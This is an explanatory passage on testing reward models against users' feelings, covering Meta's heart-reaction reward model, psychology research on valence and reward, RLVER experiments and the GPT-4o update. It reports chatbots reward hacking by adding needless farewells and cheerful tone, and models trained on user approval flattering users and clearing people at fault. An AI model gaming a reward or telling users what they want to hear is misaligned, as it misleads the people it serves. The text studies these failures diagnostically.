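A signal can stay out of the labels and the inputs and still influence which model the developers keep. Suppose a team trains ten versions, measures the affect gap of each and reports the version with the largest gap. If every true gap is zero and each measurement has a standard error of 0.05, the largest of ten independent measurements will be about 0.077 on average. Versions of one model usually resemble each other, which reduces this inflation but doesn't eliminate it.

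Measuring the chosen version again on new conversations removes this element of luck. But the signal still isn't independent, because the team picked the version that agreed best with it, including with its mistakes. If the face classifier mistakes polite smiles for pleasure, this procedure favours versions that give high scores to answers that get polite smiles.

Developers may also make the choice before there are any versions to compare. They might drop training data that lowers the gap, or stop training when the gap is largest. The simplest protection is for someone else to hold the signal and release it only once the reward model is final.

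### A worked case: heart reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that Meta built from the reactions of people using its Meta AI chatbot. Users can hold a finger on an answer and select a heart, which the paper calls a Love reaction. About one message in a thousand gets one.

The researchers first looked for a reaction that was frequent enough, easy to interpret and related to long-term satisfaction. To check the last criterion, they recorded whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They used logistic regression to relate this retention to the share of first-day answers that received each reaction, controlling for factors such as the number of prompts and image requests.

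A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. If 30% of comparable users return, 8% higher odds would correspond to about 31.6% returning. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. Thumbs-down was about as strongly related to retention as hearts were, but in the opposite direction (1/0.93 is about 1.08). Han and colleagues chose hearts, partly because hearts tended to follow encouraging and positive answers.

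The regression compares users rather than answers, which are what a reward model has to compare. Someone who enjoys talking to chatbots may give more hearts and also return more often, whatever the quality of the answers. Retention is also no longer a completely independent signal for the resulting reward model, because it influenced the choice of what the model should predict. With only three candidates, this effect is probably small.

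The team then trained a language model to predict whether an answer would receive a heart. Its input was up to ten turns of history, the latest request and the answer. The training set had a million examples, and the researchers raised the share with hearts to 10% to give the model enough of them. The model's AUC was 0.85 on 5,000 conversations from after the training period.

Some of that accuracy must come from recognising the situation. Hearts are common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often leave one when they say goodbye. A model could score well above 0.5 by noticing that a friendly conversation was ending, without judging the answer. Han and colleagues found that their model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones and sometimes penalised appropriate refusals.

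They also tested whether yes-or-no reactions from separate conversations can teach a model to rank answers to the same prompt. They took a public set of preference pairs and kept one answer from each pair, labelled as accepted or rejected. Preference accuracy was only 3% lower than with the usual training on pairs. The result is encouraging, but the labels came from direct comparisons and were probably much cleaner than hearts.

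The researchers then tested the predicted scores against live behaviour. They took ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts, and averaged each version's predicted scores on the same 10,000 prompts. The averages correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in A/B tests, in which random groups of users get different versions. With only ten versions, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. That is still a strong result, and useful for forecasting hearts. But it isn't a consistency check, because the outcome is the same kind of signal as the training labels.

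Finally, the team trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the heart model had alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered about a million prompts from real users.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live heart rate | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
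| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The predicted scores rose by 18% and 33%, which is within the margins of error of the live increases. A million prompts produced roughly 1,000, 1,100 and 1,280 hearts. The 95% interval for the smaller increase runs from about 1% to 19%, but it should be wider because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, though one user may send many.

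The chatbot also learned to say goodbye. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The version with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and in one example it answered a series of unclear messages with repeated farewells. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

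Farewells can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. If adding a "bye" to an answer doubled its chance of a heart, a rise of two percentage points in such answers would increase the heart rate by about 2%, but the actual increase was 28%. Han and colleagues found that the main change was a more cheerful tone, and that hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The test can't show whether the cheerful answers were better, because it counts a heart given for good advice the same as one given for a warm sentence.

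The helpfulness scores, by contrast, fell. They come from a separate reward model trained on expert comparisons, so they are at least independent of the hearts. Han and colleagues describe the drops as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little on a scale with an arbitrary zero. The direction is clear enough, although we should expect some loss when training serves an additional goal.

Retention would have been a more informative outcome for the A/B test. Han and colleagues point out that retention is hard to predict from individual answers, but comparing groups only requires counting who came back. They don't report retention for the three versions. The regression gives little reason to expect a visible effect, since a 28% increase on a base of 0.1% is only 0.028 percentage points, which corresponds to a rise of about 0.02% in the odds of returning. The true effect could be larger if hearts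 are a rare sign of a much broader improvement, or negative if people get tired of a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye.

### Checking that the signal carries information

An independent signal is useless if it is unrelated to reward. Before looking at any predicted rewards, the tester should check whether the signal can distinguish events already known to be good for the person from those known to be bad.

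Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) designed an early test of this kind in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care about each event and the researchers knew its reward. The viewers knew a camera was recording their reactions, but nobody asked them to teach the taxi or make faces.

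Six of the researchers then tried to work out the rewards from the reactions. Each of them watched one shortened recording per viewer next to a replay of the game, in which coloured shapes hid what the objects were. They had to rank the three objects by reward. Three objects form three pairs, and the score for a ranking was Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / 3

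A random ranking scores 0 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Cui and colleagues averaged 0.209, putting about 60% of pairs in the right order. This was not clearly better than chance (p = 0.078). The best reader scored 0.569, or 78% of pairs, which remained significant after a correction for testing six people (p = 0.004). The worst reader scored −0.176.

So the faces did contain information about reward, but most readers extracted little of it. In a reward test, a gap near zero may therefore mean only that the person or classifier reading the faces did it poorly. The tester should run the same exercise on the classifier used in the test, even if a skilled person has already passed it.

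The study also gives reasons why reactions are hard to interpret. A smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. People react after varying delays, and sometimes before the event because they anticipate it. They may also be reacting to something else in the room.

Paying people makes the true reward known, but watching a taxi for money is not much like asking a chatbot for advice. *RFM-HRI* (Batra, Pioldi et al., 2026) uses a more realistic task. A robotic hospital crash cart, which holds emergency drugs and equipment, uses speech and lights to guide people to the item they need. A hidden operator controlled the robot and made it fail on purpose. The four types of failure (speech, timing, comprehension and search) came from three years of observing such robots. The dataset records facial movements, head position, speech and self-reports from 41 participants across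 214 interactions in a laboratory and a hospital.

This is a known-groups test of the signal, because the researchers decided in advance which interactions would fail. Batra and colleagues found that valence was lower and people felt less in control after failures than after successes. Participants mostly reported confusion, annoyance and frustration after failures, and surprise, relief and confidence after successes.

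Face labels like GELI's would group a pleasantly surprised person with an angry one. People also became less confused and more frustrated as failures were repeated. A tester should therefore record how many failures came before each event, or the same mistake will seem to have a different value each time.

Participants in the crash-cart study answered the survey after watching recordings of their interactions, so they knew how each attempt had ended. Their answers may partly reflect how they judged the robot rather than how they felt at the time. The result supports using self-report to separate success from failure on this task, but it does not validate a face classifier.

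To test a chatbot, a tester could ask people to use it for tasks with checkable results, such as booking a trip within a budget, and deliberately make some of its answers wrong. People must be able to notice the errors during the test, because a signal that picks them up only later will wrongly appear useless.

### Comparing the four kinds of signal

Hearts and thumbs are a brief form of self-report that people volunteer. Follow-up messages and retention are later behaviour. The signals differ in practical ways as well as in what they measure:

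| Signal | Cost | Delay | Coverage | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Low for the tester, but interrupts the person | Seconds for a reaction, minutes or more for a survey | Poor if voluntary, good if a recruited group must answer | Developers have already trained on it, or people report a judgment instead of a feeling |
| Face | Camera, consent and a coder or classifier | From just before the event to a few seconds after | Every moment on camera, but few users agree to be filmed | The classifier misreads the expression, or the person is reacting to something else |
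| Physiology | High: sensors and usually a laboratory | Usually seconds | Continuous, for small groups | It follows arousal, so anger and excitement look alike |
| Later behaviour | Low, if logs exist | From the next message to weeks | Almost all users, but often one value for many answers | Habit or need brings people back, or developers have used the logs for training or selection |

Missing feedback is a separate problem for voluntary signals. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, Peng and colleagues found that 82% expressed no view of the answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

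The best signal depends on what the developers have already used for training. For a reward model trained on paid comparisons, follow-up messages are cheap to collect and probably independent. A company that trains on its own product logs needs another signal, such as recordings of a few hundred recruited people who use the chatbot on camera and answer a short question after each task. The face classifier can label individual turns from the recordings, and the answers help to check whether those labels are correct. Physiological measurements are most useful as a supplement. Once another signal has established whether a reaction was pleasant, they can distinguish a calm reaction from a strong one.

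## Whether positive feeling means higher reward

The affect gap rests on the assumption that, other things equal, people feel better when the true reward is higher. The true reward is the value an answer really has for the person. If this assumption fails, an independent signal can measure feelings accurately and still be a poor test of the reward model.

The test itself doesn't hold other things equal. It pools moments from many people and topics, and it needs the true reward to be higher on average at the pleased moments in the whole pool. If R is the true reward, A is 1 when the person is pleased and 0 otherwise, and p is the share of pleased moments, the gap in true reward is

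Cov(R, A) / (p(1 − p))

This can't be negative if the chance of being pleased, averaged over everything else, never falls as the reward rises. That condition can fail when the situations are pooled, even if people meet the assumption in each one.

It is also unclear how pleasure and reward are related. The conference poster *AI Alignment and Human Reward* points out that pleasure may be the reward itself or only a signal of it. If it is only a signal, a very pleasant life need not be very rewarding. People may even have several reward functions, or none. Psychologists mostly avoid this problem by having people play small games for money, where they can set the reward and ask people how they feel.

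### Reward, surprise and comparison

In *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026) sort the main theories of valence into three accounts. On the reward account, feeling depends on how good the outcome is. On the prediction error account, it depends on the outcome minus what the person expected. On the counterfactual account, it depends on the outcome minus what a different choice would have brought.

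Suppose someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip and gets a plan worth 7. They had expected 8, and a friend shows them a plan from another chatbot that is worth 5. The reward account gives a feeling of 7, the prediction error account −1 and the counterfactual account +2. If the first plan had been worth 8, each number would be 1 higher. All three accounts support the assumption that a more positive feeling means higher reward, as long as the expectation and the alternative stay the same.

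The prediction error and counterfactual accounts disagree about what happens when a person's expectations or alternatives change. If the prediction error account is right, a tester who pools people with high and low expectations is partly measuring the expectations. If the counterfactual account is right, the measurement depends partly on what else the person has seen. Annotators who rank answers see the alternatives on the screen, but most chatbot users see one answer and compare it with whatever they remember from elsewhere.

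### Happiness in a gambling game

The best-known model of these effects comes from Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*. In their main experiment, 26 people made 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble, and after every two or three choices they marked on a scale how happy they were. The model predicts happiness after trial t as

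w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

The sums run over all trials j up to t. CR is the certain amount, if the person took it. EV is the expected value of a gamble they chose, and RPE, the reward prediction error, is the gamble's outcome minus EV. The forgetting factor γ gives older trials less weight.

All three weights were positive on average, and w₃ was larger than w₂. For a gamble, the last two terms can be rewritten as

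w₂ × EV + w₃ × (outcome − EV) = w₃ × outcome − (w₃ − w₂) × EV

So a higher expectation makes people happier before they learn the outcome, but less happy with it afterward. In a version of the game that hid some outcomes, people were happier after choosing better gambles even when they never learned what they had won. Someone who smiles while an answer is still appearing may likewise be looking forward to it rather than enjoying it.

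The model explained about 47% of the variation in each person's happiness ratings, while total earnings explained little. People's money grew from £20 to £28.51 on average, while their happiness went from 60 to 54 out of 100, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Among 18,420 people who played a smartphone version, earnings also rose and happiness did not. FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one preregistered repeat of the study, which mostly confirmed the results.

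The forgetting factor averaged 0.61, so a pound won five trials ago has 0.61⁵, or about 8%, of the effect of a pound won just now. Pounds won in the trials between have a larger effect than that, so a feeling reported now partly reflects earlier events. If rewards on successive trials are unrelated and feelings are the sum of those rewards with these weights, the feeling correlates with the latest reward at √(1 − 0.61²) = 0.79, even when people report it perfectly. The factor may well differ for turns of a conversation, but some carry-over is likely.

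More reward doesn't always feel better, even at the moment of winning. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020), 75 people bet on races between two cars. They could see each car's prize, which was random, but had to learn its chance of winning. People considered both when choosing a car, but the surprise of winning or losing explained their happiness better than the difference between the points they won and the points they could expect. Blain and Rutledge conclude that happiness follows what is useful for learning, and the size of the prize was not useful for that. If the same holds for chatbots, a user's mood might show whether an answer worked, but not whether it was good or excellent.

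### Fitting the three accounts at once

All the accounts predict that people feel happier after larger rewards, so finding this doesn't distinguish between them. To tell them apart, Parr and colleagues estimated how each component affects feelings, then asked which mix of accounts would produce that pattern of effects.

A simplified case shows the method. Suppose a one-unit increase in reward raises valence by 0.8, and a one-unit increase in expected reward lowers it by 0.3. The reward account allows only an effect of reward, which we can write as (1, 0). The prediction error account requires two effects that are equal and opposite, (0.5, −0.5). The observed pattern is then

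(0.8, −0.3) = 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0.5, −0.5)

The absolute values of the two effects add up to 1.1, so the reward account gets a weight of 0.5/1.1 = 0.45 and the prediction error account gets 0.6/1.1 = 0.55. The real analysis had seven effects instead of two, and it also had a remainder that no account explained.

In the first two studies, people repeatedly chose between two abstract images and then saw the payouts of both. A standard learning model estimated the payout they expected from each image, moving the estimate part of the way towards each new payout. The brackets in the table contain 95% credible intervals.

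| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Final sample | 79 students (of 101) | 120 adults recruited online (of 191) |
| Payouts | −$5 to +$5, fixed odds | +$2 or −$2, drifting odds |
| What people rated | How they felt at the moment | How the chosen image or its payout made them feel |
| Weight of reward | 0.18 (0.05 to 0.33) | 0.71 (0.62 to 0.80) |
| Weight of prediction error | 0.50 (0.30 to 0.62) | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.07) |
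| Weight of counterfactual comparison | 0.24 (0.07 to 0.44) | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.18) |

All three accounts contributed in both studies, but their weights differed greatly between the two. Parr and colleagues had expected reward to matter more in the second study because its question directs attention to the thing received. That explanation is plausible, but the payouts and participants also changed, so we can't attribute the whole shift to the question.

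The results give testers a reason to ask "How did that answer make you feel?" rather than "How do you feel?" But asking about the answer's effect is closer to asking people to judge the answer, and the training labels already contain such judgments. A face classifier picks up whatever the person is feeling, whatever the cause, so its labels probably resemble the first study's ratings more than the second's, though neither study recorded faces.

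The third study, with a final sample of 323 students, manipulated expectations directly. Each trial began with a box that contained a gain or a loss of $2. People then chose an image, and a random draw decided whether they got the amount in the box or the image's payout, which was −5, 0 or +5 cents. When they got the image's payout, they felt better the larger it was (a standardised effect of 0.47). For the same payout, they felt worse if they had just missed a $2 gain than if they had just escaped a $2 loss (−0.14).

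These feelings also influenced later choices. People were less likely to return to an image if its payouts had arrived while the box held a gain, although the image had nothing to do with the box. This suggests context can affect preferences as well as moods. If something similar happens when raters compare answers, a reward model may learn the distortion from its training labels, and the affect labels would then agree with the model because they share its distortion. This is only a possibility, because ranking two texts is quite different from learning over dozens of trials.

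The review *Hidden Reward* argues that expected and experienced feelings explain some behaviour that observable rewards such as money cannot, and so may reveal a person's subjective value more fully. On that view, payouts and feelings can differ because the payouts measure value poorly. The review also urges researchers to test which concepts from reinforcement learning apply to feelings before relying on those concepts.

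### How a perfect reward model can fail

Expectations can weaken the affect gap or even reverse it, including when the reward model predicts the true reward exactly and the affect labels contain no errors.

Suppose an assistant is very good at programming and poor at questions about local bus routes. People expect an answer worth 8 on programming and 2 on bus routes, and they are pleased whenever they get more than they expected.

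| Context | Expected | Received | Feeling | Share of cases in this context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 8 | 9 | Pleased | 20% |
| Good | 8 | 7 | Displeased | 80% |
| Poor | 2 | 3 | Pleased | 80% |
| Poor | 2 | 1 | Displeased | 20% |

With equally many cases in each context, the pleased moments are one-fifth 9s and four-fifths 3s, with a mean of 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2. The displeased moments are four-fifths 7s and one-fifth 1s, with a mean of 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8. The affect gap is therefore 4.2 − 5.8 = −1.6, and the AUC is 0.36, also below chance. But within each context, the pleased people received exactly 2 more than the displeased people, a gap of +2.

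The two contexts differ by 6 points in quality, which gives

overall gap = 2 + 6 × (share of pleased moments from the good context − share of displeased moments from it)

In the example this is 2 + 6 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −1.6. The expression has the same form as the one for the free constant in comparison training, but here the difference between prompts is real rather than arbitrary, and the reward model's scores correctly reflect it.

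The result also holds with less extreme numbers. The gap falls to zero when a third of people are pleased in the good context and two thirds in the poor one. The result doesn't depend on mistaken expectations either. The average answer is worth 7.4 in the good context and 2.6 in the poor one, and if people expected exactly that, each answer would still please or displease them as before.

It does depend on the prediction error account. Suppose feelings also respond to the level of reward, so that

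feeling = w × (reward − 5) + (1 − w) × (reward − expectation)

where 5 is the average reward over all cases and people are pleased when the result is above zero. An answer worth 7 in the good context then produces a feeling of 3w − 1, and an answer worth 3 in the poor context produces 1 − 3w. Once w is above one third, everyone in the good context is pleased and everyone in the poor context is displeased, and the gap jumps to 7.4 − 2.6 = +4.8. Expectations hardly mattered in Parr and colleagues' second study, so people who felt as its participants did would produce the positive gap. In the first study expectations mattered much more, and the result could go either way.

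The example is most relevant when people know the assistant well, since their expectations have had time to settle. Comparing pleased and displeased moments within a context recovers the +2, provided the tester can tell which context each moment belongs to. Moments months apart are harder to compare. If an assistant improves and its users come to expect the better answers, they may be no happier than before. Their feelings would then provide no evidence in favor of a reward model that correctly scores the newer answers higher.

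### Reward values recovered from choices

In the money experiments, the researchers decided what counted as reward. Waugh, Porth and colleagues (2025), in *What do we actually want to experience?*, instead inferred the reward from what people chose, which is closer to how a preference-trained reward model works.

Their 137 students chose between two abstract images and then saw a photograph. One image led to a positive photograph 65% of the time and a negative one 15% of the time, and the other had these odds reversed. The odds switched between the images during the task. Nobody told the students about the odds or asked them to aim for pleasant photographs.

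The researchers fitted a learning model to estimate the values of positive and negative photographs, with neutral photographs fixed at zero. Someone who finds positive photographs rewarding will increasingly choose the image that produces them, and the strength of this tendency indicates how much that person values them. The model turns values into choices using the Bradley-Terry formula, plus a factor that allows some people to choose more randomly than others.

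The estimated value was 0.22 for positive photographs and −0.63 for negative ones. On average, then, people choose what they feel good about, and the affect gap depends on this link. But the choices were only weakly consistent, since the students picked the better image about 55% of the time.

Individual differences were much less clear. The students had rated some of the photographs beforehand from 1 (most negative) to 9 (most positive). The difference between a student's ratings of positive and negative photographs did not correlate with the difference between the values inferred for those two categories (r = −0.003). When the researchers used only the first 40 of the 80 relevant choices, the correlation was 0.17. In a second study with attractive and less attractive faces, it was 0.23 for female faces and 0.21 for male faces.

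In the photograph study, noise is at least as good an explanation as Waugh and colleagues' suggestion that choices reveal reward processes people can't fully report. The choices were so close to chance that the estimate for any one student must be rough, and a rough estimate can't correlate strongly with anything. A model that used the students' own ratings as the values predicted their choices about as well as the model with inferred values. The difference was less than half its standard error.

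The affect gap needs only the average difference, so the weak correlations don't rule it out. They do give reason to doubt a more ambitious test that uses the strength of a person's feeling to measure the size of the reward. Someone who smiles broadly doesn't necessarily value an answer more than someone who barely smiles.

### Feeling good about a bad answer

Positive feelings can also mislead when people enjoy being told something false or unhelpful. Comparing moments within a context doesn't solve this problem, because the feeling comes from the answer itself rather than from what surrounded it.

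Consider people who describe a quarrel in which they were at fault. Half of the answers reassure them that they did nothing wrong, and half name the fault. An accurate reward model gives 0 to reassurance and 1 to naming the fault. In a share s of cases, the person is pleased by reassurance and displeased by criticism, and in the remaining cases it's the other way round. The pleased moments then have a mean reward of 1 − s and the displeased ones a mean of s, so the affect gap is

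(1 − s) − s = 1 − 2s

A flattering reward model with the opposite scores has a gap of 2s − 1. If s is 0.7, the accurate model's gap is −0.4 and the flattering model's is +0.4, so the test picks the flattering model. If s is 0.25, the test picks the accurate model, but only because the people who want reassurance are in the minority.

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined the effects of training on reactions from such a mixture. They used RLVER, which trains an empathetic chatbot in conversations with simulated users. A language model plays each user, and the emotion score it reports at the end is the reward. In RLVER's standard set of 500 user profiles, 24.6% describe someone who privately wants to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers trained versions of a small chatbot with this share set to 0%, 12%, 24.6% and 50%. They never showed the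 chatbot what a user wanted.

They then tested the chatbots on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Two language models from different families, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4, were used to check whether each reply cleared the poster without naming any fault. Two people also labelled a sample of 150 replies. On the 132 where they agreed, the models' labels matched theirs in 97% and 96% of cases.

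Before training, the chatbot cleared 34% of the posters who were at fault, with Qwen as the judge. Training without any validation-seeking users left the rate at 34–36%. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of such users raised the rate by 3.1 points with Qwen as the judge and 4.4 with Gemma.

Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. When the researchers added a request to be told directly about any fault, the share of at-fault posters who were cleared still rose by 11 percentage points after training with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, compared with 13 points without the request. Under a third, more lenient judge, GLM-4-9B, the share also rose for posters who asked for honesty, but by a smaller 1.1 points for each 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers.

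The chatbot could still tell the two kinds of poster apart at least as well as before. It initially cleared 61% of posters who were not at fault and 34% of those who were. Zhang and colleagues separated discrimination, the distance between these two rates on a normal-distribution scale, from the threshold for clearing anyone. As the share of validation-seekers rose from 0% to 50%, the threshold clearly fell and discrimination rose slightly. Changes of that size would raise the two rates to about 79% and 50%. A tester who checked only whether posters not at fault were still cleared more often than those at fault would miss the drop in the threshold.

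In a control experiment directly relevant to consistency checks, the researchers replaced the emotion score with a rating of the whole dialogue from 1 to 10. The rating model was given neither the user's goal nor the emotion score, and its instructions didn't mention agreement. Its ratings still correlated with the emotion scores at 0.76. With the rating as the reward, raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% led to a 13.1-point increase in the clearing of at-fault posters who had asked for honesty. With the emotion score, the increase was 17.4 points.

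The emotion score and the dialogue rating had a correlation of 0.76. That would probably have satisfied anyone using the score to test the rating, but it did not reveal a problem that came from the mixture of users. The rater could read users' reactions in the dialogue, so its ratings plausibly favored the validation that some users wanted. When no users sought validation, training on the same rating left the chatbot where it had started.

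The users in these experiments were programs, and their emotion scores may not resemble human feelings. The controlled experiments covered one kind of conversation and mainly one chatbot, with a partial repeat on a second. No controlled experiment has tested whether the effect occurs with real users, but one large incident involving them is well documented.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

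On 2 May, OpenAI gave a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI published no measurements, so we can't tell how much the new reward contributed.

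Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations had shown no problems, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the new version because of the users' response.

The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because OpenAI's A/B tests also count thumbs ratings, much as Meta's test of its heart-trained chatbot counted hearts. The testers who had doubts were judging the answers against OpenAI's written principles for the model, so their judgment was the more independent signal.

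### When a signal is useful without being the goal

OpenAI still describes users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Users' feelings can likewise help to test a reward model without assuming that a good assistant is one that keeps people happy.

This reply is sound under certain conditions, most importantly that nobody trains the assistant to raise the signal. If pleasure and quality agree in 90% of ordinary conversations, comparing rewards with pleasure in those conversations is informative. But training on the signal reinforces whatever raises it, including in the other 10%, and makes those cases more common. The agreement measured before training may then no longer hold.

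Users' feelings can reflect quality only if they can notice it at the time. A user can see immediately that a program doesn't run or that a restaurant is in the wrong city, but not that a dosage is wrong or that a contract omits a clause. In cases like the last two, a confident mistake may please them more than a correct answer with caveats.

Finally, the truth must be welcome often enough. In the quarrel example, the test favours the accurate model only when s is below one half, and it gives a clear result only when s is well below that. Requests for a recipe or a bug fix should easily meet this condition, but medical results, feedback on someone's novel and disputes with a partner may not. Reporting the gap separately for such topics is safer than letting many harmless requests outweigh them. Emotional support is unusual because feeling better is part of what the person came for, so affect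 measures some of the goal directly, although the validation-seekers in RLVER came for support too.

A tester can check these conditions on a small sample before relying on the signal. People who know the subject grade a few hundred answers without seeing how users reacted, and the tester then compares the average grades of answers that pleased users and answers that didn't. If the pleasing answers don't get higher grades, a positive affect gap in that setting isn't evidence that the reward model recognises good answers.

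## How label noise and sample size change the result

Even where people do feel better about better answers, some of the tester's labels of their feelings are wrong. These errors put some pleased people in the comparison group and some unmoved people in the pleased group. This usually shrinks the affect gap (attenuation), and a smaller gap takes more conversations to detect.

### How wrong labels shrink the gap

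Suppose a test covers 1,000 turns, and the listener is actually pleased in 200 of them. A face classifier with a sensitivity of 0.7 labels 70% of those 200 turns positive. Its specificity is 0.9, so it labels 90% of the remaining 800 as "other".

| | Labelled positive | Labelled other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really pleased | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Not pleased | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

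The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive labels that are right, here 140/220 = 0.64. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of negative labels that are right, here 720/780 = 0.92.

Let the mean predicted reward be a for pleased turns and b for the rest. If the classifier's mistakes have nothing to do with the reward, the turns it gets wrong have the same means as the turns it gets right. Each labelled group is then a mixture:

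mean at positive labels = PPV × a + (1 − PPV) × b

mean at other labels = (1 − NPV) × a + NPV × b

Subtracting one from the other gives

measured gap = (a − b) × (PPV + NPV − 1)

In the example, the factor is 0.64 + 0.92 − 1 = 0.56, so a standardised gap of 0.18 shrinks to 0.10. The raw gap shrinks by the same factor because the standard deviation is computed over all turns, regardless of label. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) traces this result to a 1973 paper by the economist Aigner.

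This classifier is right 86% of the time but still loses 44% of the gap. Accuracy is a poor guide here because labelling every turn "other" would be right 80% of the time and measure nothing. The fraction of the gap that remains also depends on how often people are pleased. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it is 0.63 if people are pleased in half of the turns, but only 0.25 if they are pleased in 5% of them, because false positives then outnumber true positives by almost three to one.

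If the true gap is zero, the formula gives zero no matter how noisy the labels are. *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies* makes the same point about medical research, where, in the simple case, errors of this kind make real effects harder to detect but don't produce more false ones. So noisy labels are no reason to dismiss a clear positive gap, as long as the errors are unrelated to the reward.

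### When the errors are related to the reward

The formula requires that, among turns where the person felt the same, the classifier is equally likely to make a mistake whether the reward is high or low. Otherwise, its mistakes can produce a gap when there is no real one.

Suppose a reward model's scores average 0 for both pleased and other turns, so the true gap is zero. The model gives higher scores to courteous phrases, and listeners often answer these with a polite smile that the classifier mistakes for pleasure. As a result, the 80 turns wrongly labelled positive have a mean reward of 0.45 standard deviations, while the 720 turns correctly labelled "other" have a mean of −0.05. The not-pleased turns still average zero overall, but the 220 turns labelled positive average 80 × 0.45/220 = 0.16 and the 780 labelled "other" average 720 × (−0.05)/780 = −0.05. The measured gap is 0.21, about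 twice what the same classifier would measure for a real gap of 0.18.

Farahat gives an exact formula for the general case:

measured gap = (PPV + NPV − 1) × true gap + k₁ × D₁ + k₀ × D₀

D₁ is the mean reward of the pleased turns that the classifier labels positive, minus the mean of those it labels "other". D₀ is the same difference for the not-pleased turns. The weights k₁ and k₀ depend on the error rates and are 0.24 and 0.42 in the example. With D₀ = 0.5, the last term alone gives the 0.21 (0.42 × 0.5).

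Errors of this kind can also hide a real gap. Farahat had a language model label 35,618 job advertisements as remote or not, and measured how much more the remote jobs paid. The model missed 55% of the remote jobs. It tended to miss those that mentioned remote work once in a long advertisement, and long advertisements were usually for better-paid jobs. The measured pay gap was 0.086 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.14 after correction. In the group of jobs where remote work was most common, the gap changed sign, from 0.050 with the employers' own records to −0.036 with the model's labels. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but picked them at random, about two thirds of the bias disappeared.

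A larger sample narrows the interval around the wrong value without correcting the error. Farahat drew 200 new samples of the same size from the data, and none of the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value.

Highly accurate labels can also bias the result. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, examined a widely used classifier of toxic comments that agreed with human annotators 92% of the time. It too often flagged comments in which people disclosed their race or ethnicity. Using its labels, the researchers found that comments with more likes were slightly less toxic, a relationship they could not detect with the human labels. They also warn that when an analysis includes several explanatory variables, even random errors can push an estimate away from zero. This can happen when a tester adjusts the gap for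 topic or speaker, and errors that correlate with topic or speaker are a further problem.

The risk of shared errors is greatest when the classifier and the reward model take the same text as input, because that text can cause errors in both. Labels based on facial expressions or self-report carry less of this risk, even if they are less accurate overall.

### How many turns a test needs

A test has 80% power if it would detect a real gap four times out of five. For a standardised gap d, with a share q of turns labelled positive, the number of independent turns it needs at the usual 5% significance level is about

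n = 7.85 / (d² × q × (1 − q))

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². A measured gap counts as significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap is 0.84 standard errors larger than that threshold, the measured gap will be significant in 80% of tests.

Detecting a measured gap of 0.10 when 22% of labels are positive takes 7.85/(0.01 × 0.22 × 0.78), or about 4,600 turns. With perfect labels, the gap would be 0.18 with 20% positive turns, and 1,500 turns would be enough, so the labelling errors triple the number of turns needed.

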